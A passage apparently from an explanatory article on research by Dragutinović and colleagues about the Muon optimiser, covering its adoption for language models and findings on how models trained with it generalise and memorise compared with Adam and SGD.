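On the second test, there is no sign yet that anyone has changed optimiser because of this theory. Muon became popular through a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers have since used it for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. Other researchers have also found by experiment, ahead of the theory, that it can help to apply Muon to each attention head separately instead of to all heads together. Dragutinović and colleagues think that further theory could help to justify such choices.

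Their results suggest judging an optimiser by how well the trained model generalises as well as by how fast it trains. They don't show that developers should avoid Muon, because the experiments are small and SGD is too unstable to be a realistic alternative for training large language models. For most developers, the useful comparison would be between language models trained to the same loss with Muon and with Adam, then tested on combinations of skills missing from the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues cite one related early result, in which versions of GPT-2 trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorised more than versions trained with Adam or SGD.
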